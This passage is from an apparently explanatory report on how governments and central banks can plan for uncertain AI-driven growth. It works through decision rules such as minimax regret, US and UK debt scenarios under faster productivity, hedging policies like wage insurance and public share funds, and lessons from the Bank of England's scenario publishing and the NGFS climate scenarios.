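A government that follows minimax would assume no AI effect, because that plan has the smallest maximum loss, 10. A government that follows minimax regret would hedge, because hedging is only 3 worse than the best plan if AI does little and only 2 worse if AI booms. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of combined climate and economic models, describes minimax regret as less conservative than planning for the worst outcome. The same is true here, because minimax does not count the benefits missed in a boom.

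If p is the probability of a boom, the expected loss is 10 − 6p from assuming no AI effect, 20 − 20p from assuming a boom and 13 − 11p from hedging. The government does best to assume no AI effect if p is below 60 per cent, to hedge if p is between 60 and about 78 per cent, and to assume a boom if p is higher. It doesn't need precise odds, because two ministers who put the chance of a boom at 5 and 50 per cent would choose the same plan.

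These thresholds depend heavily on the losses. If an unprepared government lost 40 in a boom instead of 4, perhaps because unemployment rose before it had set up any support, it would do best to hedge once the chance of a boom passed about 7 per cent. Economists can study how much damage a boom would do to an unprepared government even if they never agree on its probability, and that research would be more useful here than a slightly better estimate of the odds.

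Worst-case planning can also lead the government to hedge rather than assume no AI effect. Suppose it also considers a future in which AI displaces many workers and tax revenue falls, with losses of 25 if it assumed no AI effect, 18 if it assumed a boom and 15 if it hedged. The largest losses across all the futures become 25, 20 and 15, respectively, so under minimax the government would now hedge.

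The recommendation under minimax regret can depend on an option that the rule rejects. If the government drops the option of assuming a boom, which none of the worst-case rules recommended, from the original table, the best achievable loss in a boom rises from 0 to 2. The largest regret from assuming no AI effect then falls from 4 to 2, while the hedge's stays at 3, so the rule now recommends assuming no AI effect instead of hedging. An official could therefore get a preferred result by adding or removing a plan that nobody intended to adopt.

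### Between averaging and the worst case

Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to obtain p from several models. The analyst gives each model an initial weight and updates it according to how well the model predicted the data:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the model gave to the data

The analyst then chooses the plan with the lowest average loss across the models. This works well when the data favour some models over others, but growth models whose predictions agree for decades would keep the weights the analyst first gave them.

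Smooth ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, keeps these weights but penalises plans that do very badly under some model. The analyst calculates each plan's expected loss under each model, applies a function that exaggerates large losses, and averages the results. Suppose the function squares each loss and the chance of a boom is 70 per cent.

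| Plan | Average loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no AI effect | 5.8 | 41.2 |
| Assume a boom | 6.0 | 120.0 |
| Hedge | 5.3 | 53.5 |

The hedge has the lowest average loss, but assuming no AI effect has the lowest average squared loss until the chance of a boom reaches about 85 per cent. A function that exaggerates large losses more than squaring does would bring the choice closer to minimax. With no exaggeration, the method reduces to ordinary averaging. The method lets a government choose how cautious to be, but it still requires the weights. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) adds that such criteria are hard to apply to decisions that unfold over time.

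The robust rule in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* combines averaging with the worst case differently. It averages over quantities that the data can estimate, and takes the worst case over accounts of cause and effect that fit the data equally well. A finance ministry could divide its problem similarly. It can get usable odds for ordinary booms and slumps from past forecast errors, so each loss in the table of plans could be an average over those outcomes. It would then apply minimax or minimax regret only across the two columns, for which it has no usable odds.

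Climate policy offers the closest recent example of choosing across rival models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds that minimax regret leads to faster emissions cuts than a simple average over models, because doing too little causes more regret than doing too much. The two rules also disagree in the table of plans, where weighting the two futures equally would favour assuming no AI effect, while minimax regret favours the hedge. But this depends on the losses. If failed tax cuts were harder to reverse and the hedge lost 15 when AI did little, its largest regret would be 5, and minimax regret would also favour assuming no AI effect.

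### Possibilities that only partly count

All these rules require a list of possible futures, and the choice of which futures to include can decide the result before anyone applies a rule. If the government left the boom off its list, hedging would look like a pure waste of 3. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes decision theory as dealing with "known unknowns" for this reason.

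Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose letting a possibility count in part by giving each future a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers do not have to add up to 1, so a minister can take a boom more seriously without taking anything else less seriously. In their version of minimax regret, the government multiplies the regret in each future by that future's degree of membership.

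Suppose "AI does little" has full membership and a boom has membership m. The largest regret from assuming no AI effect becomes 4m, while the largest regret from hedging is still 3. The government should therefore hedge only if m is above 0.75. This removes the sudden change in policy when a future is added to the list, but someone still has to choose m. Dominitz and Manski call this a subjective task, and they plan research on whether real decision makers find the idea useful.

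They also allow for a future that nobody has described. The government can't predict what would happen in it, but may be able to estimate the most that its choice of plan could matter there. If no plan could do more than 2 worse than the best one, the largest regrets stay at 4, 10 and 3, and the hedge is still the right choice. But if the hedge relied on complicated tax rules that might fail in unfamiliar conditions, its regret there might be as high as 5. The government would then do better to assume no AI effect, which has a largest regret of 4, even if it thought a boom was a real possibility.

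## What do AI scenarios show for the public finances?

In July 2026, Dynan and colleagues estimated how US federal debt would change under four AI scenarios, to which they attached no probabilities. They started from CBO's long-term baseline, which already includes a small allowance for AI and in which federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056. The table gives their assumptions and the debt that would follow if Congress changed no policies.

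| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Gain in GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | none | none | | | 175 |
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 pp | none | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% | 136 |
| 2. Greater inequality | 0.5 pp | none | Top fifth, through wages and capital | 16% | 126 |
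| 3. Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 pp | 2% | Top fifth, through wages and capital | 16% | 126 |
| 4. Capital wins | 1 pp | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 35% | 126 |

Debt ends up 39 percentage points of GDP below the baseline if everyone shares the gains, and 49 points below it in the three less equal scenarios. In all four scenarios, debt is still well above today's level.

### From productivity to debt

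Economists usually track government debt with a simple equation, in which debt and the deficit are shares of GDP:

debt next year ≈ debt this year × (1 + r − g) + primary deficit

Here r is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the growth rate of GDP, and the primary deficit is the deficit before interest payments. If r equals g and the primary deficit is zero, debt stays at the same share of GDP.

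With shared gains, GDP is 16 per cent higher after thirty years, so g is about 0.5 percentage points higher each year. When debt is as big as a year's GDP, that would save a lot if interest rates stayed the same, but CBO expects them to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does, which is also 0.5 points here. Once the Treasury has refinanced its old debt at the new rates, r − g is about where it started. A lasting improvement therefore has to come mainly from a smaller primary deficit, as it does in the estimates by Dynan and colleagues.

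| Source of the change, with shared gains | Effect on debt after 30 years |
|---|---|
| Spending other than interest grows more slowly than GDP | −30 points |
| Revenue grows slightly faster than GDP | −2 points |
| Existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, less the extra interest on it | −7 points |
| Total | −39 points |

Revenue contributes little because it rises only slightly faster than incomes. Growth moves some people into higher tax brackets, because the thresholds rise with prices rather than wages, but after three decades this adds 0.14 per cent of GDP to annual revenue.

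Spending grows more slowly than GDP for several reasons. Social Security, the federal pension, bases a new retiree's benefit on wages and afterwards raises it only with prices. If wages grew 0.5 percentage points a year faster, the benefit of someone twenty years into retirement would be nearly 10 per cent lower relative to the average wage than in the baseline. Fewer people would qualify for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. CBO also assumes that faster growth would not change the cost of Medicare, which covers older people, in the first ten years.

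The budgets that Congress sets each year, for areas such as defence, transport and science, would fall from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056. In its own scenarios, CBO assumes that growth doesn't affect these budgets, so they would fall to 4.0 per cent. Dynan and colleagues rejected that assumption because this spending has shown no trend as a share of GDP in recent decades.

### If spending catches up

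The same history casts doubt on much of the 39-point gain. Dynan and colleagues point out that federal revenue, the non-defence spending that Congress sets each year, and spending on the smaller benefit programmes have all had no trend relative to GDP for sixty years. They say the improvement may be "at least partly illusory".

If Congress kept revenue and non-interest spending at their baseline shares of GDP, only the 7 points from existing debt would remain, and debt would reach about 168 per cent of GDP instead of 136. The outcome would probably be between the two, because Congress might let the defence budget grow with the economy but leave the pension rules unchanged.

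British projections depend on spending in the same way. In the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), TFP grows by 1.0 per cent a year in the long run, partly because AI has a growing effect. If it grew by 1.3 per cent instead, debt would be lower by about 120 per cent of GDP by 2075-76. But when the OBR held non-interest spending constant as a share of GDP, in line with the broad trend of the past fifty years, faster growth reduced debt only slightly.

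CBO has good reason to publish a projection in which spending lags behind the economy, because its job is to show what happens under current law. But the projected gain comes from pensioners falling further behind workers and public services shrinking relative to the rest of the economy. Politicians who want to use that gain have to accept these effects, because the same money can't both lower debt and pay for better services.

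### Wages or profits

Greater inequality lowers debt in these scenarios, at least when some of the gains come as wages. Households in the top fifth pay an average of 25.9 per cent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 per cent for all households. If the top fifth receives all the extra income, the government collects more of it. More people stay on Medicaid, which offsets part of the extra revenue, but debt is still 10 points lower than when the gains are shared.

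The effect reverses when the gains go to capital alone. Dynan and colleagues assumed that half of the extra capital income would come from new investments that only just cover their costs, on which the tax rate is about 10 per cent. The other half would come from existing assets and unusually high profits. Companies pay 21 per cent on those profits, and shareholders then pay an effective 9 per cent on what remains:

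1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 28 per cent

The average of 10 and 28 per cent is 19 per cent, which Dynan and colleagues lowered to 15 per cent to allow for evasion. With the 15 per cent rate, growth twice as fast as in the second scenario reduces debt by the same 49 points. If workers in the top fifth shared the gains with owners of capital, the reduction would be 94 points, and debt would be lower than it is today.

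The results are so sensitive to the tax rate that the allowance for evasion alone changes them by about 16 points. The first and third rows below are rough estimates based on a straight line through the two published results.

| Average tax rate on the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 10% (all of it from new investment) | about 28 points |
| 15% (the published assumption) | 49 points |
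| 19% (no allowance for evasion) | about 66 points |
| 25.9% (top-fifth workers share the gains) | 94 points |

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale found a similar effect within a few years. They estimate that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 per cent, in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* compares the $216 billion with the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO expects that year. Even the doubled gain would cover only about a fifth of the deficit.

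A large shift of income towards capital may not happen. The Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) points out that labour's share of American income stayed mostly between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023, despite enormous technological change. This is a good reason not to treat a falling labour share as certain, but machines could not do most cognitive work during that period. ITIF also warns that taxing capital more heavily would discourage investment.

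### Lost jobs and longer lives

Job losses appear to cost the budget nothing in the scenarios by Dynan and colleagues. The third scenario displaces about 3 million workers at any given time, yet debt is the same as in the second because they assume that other workers make up the lost output, perhaps by working longer hours. In the fourth scenario, extra investment makes it up. They acknowledge that debt would fall by less if the lost work reduced GDP, and they left out the cost of extra benefits for people without jobs.

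The Budget Lab at Yale included both costs in scenarios it published in May 2026. It used its own model with nine simultaneous equations and assumed productivity would grow by 2.5 per cent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 per cent over the past decade. The debt figures below are as Axios reported them.

| Case | Debt in 2035 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118 |
| AI surge with full employment | 100.3 |
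| AI surge, fewer people in the labour force, $5,500 a year in aid for each displaced worker | about 108 |
| The same, with about $42,000 a year in aid | 112 |

Raising aid by about $36,500 a person adds 4 points to debt. At that rate, the first $5,500 adds only about 0.6 points, so most of the rise from 100.3 to 108 comes from fewer people working. Hardly anyone needs support in the case where debt stabilises, although Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, reported that stabilising the debt would mean forgoing support for displaced workers. Cutting aid in the other cases would recover less than half of the lost improvement.

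Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) modelled a much larger shock in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* In their scenario, a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity lowers the deficit in 2036 by about 5 per cent of GDP, leaving it at about 2 per cent. They then added five costs that could together offset more than half of the gain: people live longer and draw more benefits, fewer people work, income shifts to capital, interest rates rise, and rivalry over AI pushes up defence spending.

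Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reported that interest payments would be about $60 billion higher in 2036 and that defence would cost over $350 billion more across the decade. The $2.2 trillion in the headline is roughly 5 per cent of GDP in 2036, so losing half of it means losing $1.1 trillion. Even if all the extra defence spending fell in 2036, defence and interest together would account for less than half of that loss. The rest has to come from 3 million more people of retirement age, about 6 million fewer people working, and lower average tax rates.

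The fiscal cost of longer lives is easy to overlook because nearly everybody wants to live longer. It was already prominent in an earlier paper, *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024), which modelled AI's effects on mortality, productivity, and the price of and demand for healthcare. Depending on which effects dominated, AI could cut the annual deficit by 1.5 per cent of GDP by 2044 or raise it by 1 per cent. The deficit would rise if AI lengthened lives but did little for productivity.

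### What official scenarios cover

Official bodies publish smaller variations. The OBR varies productivity growth by half a point either way, which gave paths of 1.5 and 0.5 per cent around its November 2025 forecast of 1.0 per cent. The same variations would change the October 2026 forecast of £67 billion of borrowing in 2030-31 to about £17 billion on the fast path or £107 billion on the slow one.

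Most of the gain on the fast path again depends on how much the government spends. Output would be about 2.5 per cent higher after five years, in an economy worth about £3.7 trillion. Since the government collects about 43 per cent of GDP in revenue, the extra output would bring in about £40 billion (3,700 × 0.025 × 0.43) without any rise in the average tax rate. Borrowing would fall by £50 billion only if the government left nearly all of that extra revenue unspent.

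For the United States, CBO (2025) published paths for federal debt under different rates of TFP growth, and Dynan and colleagues based their estimates on the path with 0.5 percentage points of extra growth. CBO's yearly report on the budget's sensitivity to the economy covers only changes that would worsen the budget. The four scenarios in the 2026 edition each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits from 2027 to 2036. Even the largest increase is less than 2 per cent of the projected deficits of $24.4 trillion.

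None of these official scenarios includes transformative growth. In the OBR's faster long-run path, TFP grows by 1.3 per cent a year, which only matches the average of the three decades before the financial crisis. In its medium-term path, output per hour grows by 1.5 per cent a year, less than half the rate Britain achieved between 1946 and 1973. Growth isn't much faster in the academic scenarios. Even in the scenario where capital wins, American GDP grows only about 1 percentage point a year faster than in the baseline. That scenario is transformative in how income is divided, since the shares going to labour and capital nearly reverse.

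The official scenario sets also cover few of AI's other effects. The OBR names a shift from wages to profits as a risk but leaves it out of its faster path. It also varies productivity and population in separate scenarios, although AI could change productivity, employment and life expectancy together.

### Results that survive a change of assumptions

Across these studies, faster productivity growth usually improves the budget. The exceptions are the version of *The Fiscal Frontier* in which health effects dominate and the model in the Washington Examiner article, in which interest and healthcare costs grow faster than revenue. But growth of this size rarely brings American debt down from today's level. Debt stays roughly flat in Yale's case with full employment, and it falls only in the variant by Dynan and colleagues with 1 point of extra TFP growth and gains for top-fifth workers.

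The size of the improvement is much less reliable. Harris and colleagues found that the GDP growth rate had by far the largest effect on projected deficits, but other assumptions also matter. In the scenario with shared gains, debt would fall by 39 points. It would fall by 51 if interest rates did not rise at all, but by only about 7 if spending and revenue kept their baseline shares of GDP. The result in this scenario therefore depends more on assumptions about how Congress sets spending and revenue than on assumptions about interest rates.

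### A boom outside the official range

A Brookings article on tax policy describes a possible later stage of AI in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of the surplus in data centres and power plants, so the companies report little taxable profit and pay few wages. GDP could then grow very fast while tax revenue barely rose.

As an illustration with invented round numbers, suppose that without AI a government would collect 18 per cent of GDP in ten years' time and spend 20 per cent, leaving a primary deficit of 2 per cent. Suppose AI then raises annual growth by 5 percentage points, so GDP in that year is 61.5 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

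| | Government collects 15% of the extra income | Government collects 5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays at its planned amount | surplus of 4.5% of GDP | surplus of 0.7% |
| Spending keeps pace with GDP | deficit of 3.1% | deficit of 7.0% |

The same boom could thus produce a healthy surplus or a deficit more than three times the original. A budget office could publish such a table without estimating the boom's probability, and a legislature would learn from it that the tax system needs attention before such growth arrives. The example leaves out interest, which could move the results either way, and assumes that the government's costs don't change. If AI also put millions of people out of work, even the upper row would be optimistic. A basic income of $15,000 a year for everybody, one of the responses that Dynan and colleagues consider, would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly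 as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest.

### Buying insurance

A government that knew a boom was coming would not know from that alone whether to borrow more or less. Dynan and colleagues explain that a country expecting to be richer has a reason to consume some of the gains early, but higher returns on investment also give it a reason to save. They conclude that this kind of analysis gives no clear answer on the right deficit, and look instead for policies that would be useful in several scenarios.

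Waiting for better evidence would let Congress aim its response at the problems that appear, but those problems could become entrenched before it acted. Imports from China contributed to the loss of 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, and much of the debate about what to do came after the damage. If AI's gains go mostly to owners of capital, those owners may become powerful enough to block a later response.

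Dynan and colleagues therefore suggest starting some programmes on a small scale. One is a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which from 1962 helped workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid for training and gave older workers wage insurance, which covered half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. The programme has been closed to newly displaced workers since mid-2022. Research that Dynan and colleagues cite found that wage insurance raised employment and earnings in the short run. A small scheme would also give officials a working system to expand if job losses grew.

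Another suggestion is for the government to begin buying shares through a public investment fund. The fund would gain most in the scenario where profits rise at the expense of wages, which is also when taxes on wages would raise less than expected. Under Brainard's rule, this kind of positive covariance justifies a larger response. But a fund that borrows to buy shares can lose money, and the budget could look better than it is if forecasters counted the fund's expected returns without allowing for the risk.

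Congress could also legislate for aid to begin automatically when unemployment stays above a set level, or for share purchases to begin when capital's share of income passes a threshold. The threshold for capital's share is hard to set. On ITIF's figures, that share is usually 36 to 43 per cent, if everything that doesn't go to labour counts as capital income. A threshold of 40 per cent would therefore have started the purchases in ordinary times. A threshold of 45 per cent would avoid that, but could start them too late. In the scenario where capital wins, GDP is only 9 per cent higher after ten years. If all of that gain went to capital, its share would rise from 40 per cent to just 45 per cent ((40 + 9) ÷ 109), so the purchases would begin about a decade after the shift did.

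An unemployment trigger could miss most of the people it is meant to help. In the same scenario, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points while labour force participation falls by 4, and people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. A trigger tied to the share of adults in work would cover both groups, although forecasters would have to adjust it for an ageing population. False alarms would matter less for aid to workers than for share purchases, since people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need help too.

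These policies are hedges, and minimax regret would favour them only if they were cheap enough in a future where AI has little effect. Dynan and colleagues think the costs might not be large, partly because trade and older technologies will keep displacing workers anyway, but did not estimate them. CBO could estimate them without forecasting AI, by costing a small retraining scheme or share fund against its existing baseline.

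## Do published scenarios lead to better decisions?

Dynan and colleagues could suggest hedges without giving odds because they had worked out how each AI future would affect the budget. A fan chart of federal debt would have shown only how far off the forecast might be. It would look the same whether the debt fell because pensions lagged behind wages or because companies paid more tax, even though Congress would have to respond differently to each.

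A scenario spells out how an outcome would come about. A government can also test one tax plan against several scenarios to see where it fails, and prepare its response in advance. It is difficult to show that this improves decisions, because nobody can rerun a crisis with the same officials but without the scenarios. Most of the evidence is about what officials did with their scenarios and how accurate the scenarios were.

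### Four exercises with one name

People use the word scenario for at least four exercises.

| Exercise | What the forecaster changes | Question it answers | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity test | One number, with the rest fixed | How much does the result depend on this number? | Productivity growth is 0.5 pp faster |
| Conditional forecast | One or more assumptions, with a model working out the rest | What would probably follow? | Firms double their spending on data centres |
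| Stress test | A severe shock to a particular plan or institution | Would it survive? | Wages fall by a tenth and take tax revenue with them |
| Narrative scenario | Several things together, including how the economy works | What would this future be like, and what would we do? | AI does most office work, profits soar and employment falls |

A stress test can also start from a failure and work back to its possible causes. In Britain, productivity growth about 0.2 percentage points below forecast would use up the £15 billion margin on the fiscal target. The chancellor can then ask what might cause such a shortfall, without first deciding how likely it is.

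Official central forecasts also depend on assumptions. CBO's baseline assumes current law, and the Bank of England's forecast has assumed that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets. These assumptions can produce forecasts that few people believe. In August 2022 the Bank projected high inflation and a long recession, partly because it had to assume that the government would not help households with their energy bills, although almost everyone expected it to.

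### What Bernanke found

That projection is one of the examples in a review that the Bank commissioned from Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, after inflation far exceeded the Bank's forecasts. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's accuracy had fallen sharply, but so had that of the six other central banks he examined. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) similarly found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors.

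Bernanke was more critical of how the Bank used its forecast. A committee choosing between interest rates of 4 and 4.5 per cent needs to compare what would happen under each, which it can't do with one forecast. The Bank's outdated software also made alternatives slow to produce. And because staff built each forecast by adjusting the last one, they could be slow to notice that the economy had changed.

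He recommended abolishing the Bank's fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, added little to what the Bank could say more directly, and attracted little public attention. They were also based on a fixed path for interest rates, which exaggerated the range of outcomes because the Bank would change rates if inflation moved far from target.

Bernanke wanted to replace them with a discussion of risks and past errors, and a few scenarios published beside the central forecast. Some scenarios would compare interest rate paths or show the effect of a shock such as higher oil prices. Others, the most relevant to AI, would test how the Bank's policy would perform if the Bank had misunderstood how the economy works. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations but said it would phase them in, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*.

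### The Bank without a central forecast

In April 2026, during the war in the Middle East, the Bank of England dropped its single forecast and published three scenarios instead. Dropping the forecast went further than Bernanke had proposed. The scenarios differed in the path of energy prices and in second-round effects, which are the further rises in wages and prices that more expensive energy can cause.

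| Scenario | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow the futures market | None | A little over 3½% | A little below 2% |
| B | Similar peak, but stay higher | Modest | A little over 3½% | Close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Over 6% | About 2½% |

In April the Bank of England held its interest rate at 3.75 per cent and said it would respond more strongly if second-round effects looked likely to be stronger, for example because the energy shock had become much larger and more persistent. By November energy prices had risen much further, and the Bank raised the rate to 4 per cent even though it still saw little sign of second-round effects. This was consistent with its April statement, but the statement had put no numbers on the conditions for a stronger response, so outsiders could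 not have worked out in advance which oil price would lead to a rate rise.

The scenarios also made the decision harder to explain. In June, the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, complained that they encouraged each committee member to want a personal scenario, which detracted somewhat from the collective view that determines the decision (Cyprus Mail, *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy*, 2026). Charles Bean, a former deputy governor, objected to replacing the committee's best collective judgement with a staff projection that members need only consider a reasonable baseline. In MNI's *BOE Needs More Varied Scenarios*, he called such a baseline "pretty worthless as a communication device", because outsiders want to know what the people who vote on interest rates think.

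Other former committee members said in Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* that the approach suited very uncertain times. Alan Taylor, a current member, took a middle position in *Central reservations* (2026). He argued that nobody can build an upside or downside scenario without knowing what it departs from, so a central forecast exists even when the Bank doesn't publish it. He therefore published his own, which combined market energy prices with the Bank's usual view of second-round effects and lay between scenarios A and B.

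Taylor also pointed out that the energy path and the strength of second-round effects rose together across the Bank's three published scenarios. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much each one mattered. He plotted all nine combinations of the three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects. The energy path explained most of the differences in the first year, and the strength of second-round effects mattered mainly in the second and third.

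The Bank has since brought back a central projection, and its November report adds two scenarios. In one, inflation is higher than expected, and simple policy rules imply much higher interest rates. In the other, demand is weaker, and the same rules imply rates similar to the central case at first and lower later. The committee therefore needs to judge the risk of higher inflation now, but can wait to decide whether demand will weaken. It could not have learned from a fan chart of inflation which question was urgent.

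### Stockholm, Frankfurt and Washington

Central banks differ most over whether to include their own response in a scenario. Sweden's Riksbank publishes relatively few scenarios but shows how its policy rate would react in them. The European Central Bank (ECB) leaves that reaction out of its scenarios. As Bernanke noted, this makes a shock look worse than it would be, because the central bank would act to limit the damage.

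Including the central bank's response in a scenario can make a shock look too mild. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, raised this problem in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses from people who follow the Bank. The central bank in a model may recognise the new situation at once, whereas a real one has to interpret volatile data that statisticians later revise. The Bank conceded in April that its simple policy rules assume everybody knows which scenario is unfolding. A lasting rise of one percentage point in productivity growth could take six years to detect, so an AI scenario in which officials respond perfectly in the first year leaves out much of the danger.

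The ECB also keeps a library of scenarios, which it reviews continuously, so that its staff do not have to invent them during a crisis. Taylor wants the Bank to do the same.

The Federal Reserve's staff write alternative scenarios for its policymakers, but the public sees them only about five years later. In 2025 Bernanke proposed that the Fed publish a staff forecast with scenarios every quarter. Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, compared his two reviews in *Central bank communications and uncertainty*. She described the Bank's move away from a single forecast as "quite a philosophical change", because the Bank had based both its analysis and its announcements on that forecast. The Fed's starting point would be different, since it has never explained its decisions through one official forecast that the whole committee takes responsibility for.

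### The pandemic scenarios, five years on

Forecasters rarely check their scenarios afterwards. An exception is the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), which compares three scenarios from July 2020 with what happened. Output regained its pre-pandemic peak by early 2021 in the upside scenario, at the end of 2022 in the central one, and in the third quarter of 2024 in the downside one. The table compares the central scenario with the outcome five years later.

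| | Central scenario, July 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in real GDP to 2024-25 | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Rise in consumer prices to 2024-25 | 7.7% | 23.8% |
| Rise in average earnings to 2024-25 | 13.7% | 25.6% |
| Bank of England interest rate in 2024-25 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Oil price in 2024-25 | $43 a barrel | $78 a barrel |
| Government borrowing in 2024-25 | £116 billion | £152 billion |

(Growth in GDP looks high because it starts from the slump.)

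The scenarios projected output well. Actual GDP mostly ran between the central and upside paths and finished broadly in line with the central one. Borrowing rose enormously and then fell quickly, as the scenarios had projected. Anyone deciding in 2020 whether Britain could afford to support workers through the lockdowns had a reasonable guide to the next two years.

Inflation was the biggest failure, and the scenarios could not have given any warning of it because all three used the same inflation path. The OBR had assumed that the pandemic would reduce supply and demand together and so put little pressure on prices. Few people questioned that assumption, and the OBR kept it in every scenario while varying the speed of recovery, which was widely debated. No scenario in 2020 could reasonably have included the energy shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but inflation was already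 well above the assumed path in 2021.

The central scenario was close on borrowing because two large errors mostly offset each other. It put borrowing in 2024-25 at about 5 per cent of GDP, and the actual figure was 5.2 per cent. But spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher, leaving an error of £36 billion in borrowing. If tax thresholds had risen with prices instead of staying frozen, receipts would have covered less of the extra spending. A budget office's AI scenario could also get borrowing roughly right by underestimating both the tax from a boom and the cost of supporting displaced workers.

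The OBR could not fully explain the errors either. For later forecasts, it separated the error in tax receipts into the part due to the economy and the part due to its tax models. It could not do this for July 2020 because it lacked rules of thumb consistent with that scenario. Its evaluation also does not test whether ministers made better decisions with the scenarios than they would have made without them.

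### Thirty years of climate

Central banks faced a similar problem earlier with climate change, which also has a long horizon and no reliable odds. In 2017 a group of them founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which published its first scenarios in 2020. Its modellers start with a climate policy, such as an early or a delayed rise in carbon prices, and calculate the emissions that would follow. A climate model turns the emissions into temperatures, a damage function turns the temperatures into lost output, and an economic model uses these results to estimate growth, inflation and interest rates for individual countries. The main families of scenarios are an orderly transition, a disorderly one, and a "hot house world" in which governments do too little. The NGFS attaches no probabilities to them and says they are not forecasts.

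In 2021 the Bank of England asked large banks and insurers to estimate their losses over thirty years in three climate scenarios based on the NGFS's work. It found that climate risks might reduce their annual profits by 10 to 15 per cent on average. The Bank did not use the results to set capital requirements, and treated the exercise partly as a way to make firms collect data and think about their plans. Firms could gain this modest benefit even if none of the three scenarios came true.

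The damage function has been the weakest step in the analysis. In 2023, British actuaries and climate scientists at the University of Exeter argued that financial firms were using scenarios that left out tipping points and other severe effects, which made even a very hot world look affordable. In 2024 the NGFS adopted a new damage function, which raised estimated losses by 2050 two- to fourfold, to about 15 per cent of world output under current policies. *Nature* retracted the study behind that function in December 2025, after critics showed that faulty data for Uzbekistan had distorted its results.

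Banks that had treated the published losses as forecasts therefore had to accept first a much higher figure and then serious doubt about it. The NGFS had varied climate policy carefully, but within each edition the losses in every scenario depended heavily on one disputed relationship. AI scenarios have a similar weak point in the step from AI capabilities to economic growth. A set of scenarios that varied only the speed of AI progress, with the same formula for turning progress into growth, would hide economists' larger disagreement, which is about that formula.

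### The pull of the middle

Goodhart predicted that readers would ignore the outer scenarios, as they had ignored the outer bands of the fan chart. He had sometimes considered publishing an even number of scenarios, so that readers would have no central case to choose, but rejected the idea because he expected "a howl of rage" from politicians and journalists.

Taylor described the reaction as mostly positive when the Bank dropped its central forecast in 2026, and the expected rage did not come. But the Bank published three scenarios, A, B and C, which readers could wrongly take as low, middle and high cases. The unpublished central case lay between A and B. C was far from a mirror image of A, since Bank staff had set C's energy prices at about the 95th percentile of what options markets implied.

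The easiest remedy for a fiscal authority is to keep the official baseline and label it as such, so that readers can see what the scenarios depart from.

### Who picks the extremes?

There are a huge number of possible scenarios, and Goodhart thought choosing among them was even more arbitrary than constructing a fan chart. Some important scenarios are also politically impossible to publish. He doubted that the Bank could publish what would happen under each candidate for the American presidency, or if investors lost confidence in British government debt. A finance ministry might be equally reluctant to publish an AI scenario in which its own tax system fails.

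Shamik Dhar, an economist who once ran the Bank's forecast process, suggested in *The Bernanke Review* that separate "red teams" should each develop a plausible story by whatever method they liked, and the committee should choose among the stories. This would make it harder for one group to select convenient extremes, although the committee could still reject embarrassing stories. Publishing a list of rejected scenarios, with reasons, would help prevent this.

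In *Making scenarios add up*, Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested the Bank's April scenarios by turning them into probability distributions and finding the weighted mixture that best matched what British firms expected inflation to be a year later. The best match gave B nearly two thirds of the weight, C one third and A almost none. A's low weight need not mean it was unlikely, since its inflation path was very similar to B's in the first year. The mixture covered 99 per cent of the risks in each part of the distribution they examined. Without C, coverage fell to between 87 and 89 per cent, so the extreme scenario was worth including.

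This method needs a trustworthy distribution to match scenarios against, and none exists for AI. The nearest substitute is the survey by Karger and colleagues, whose pooled forecasts stop at 10 per cent growth. A scenario with 15 per cent growth would therefore appear to cover none of the distribution.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

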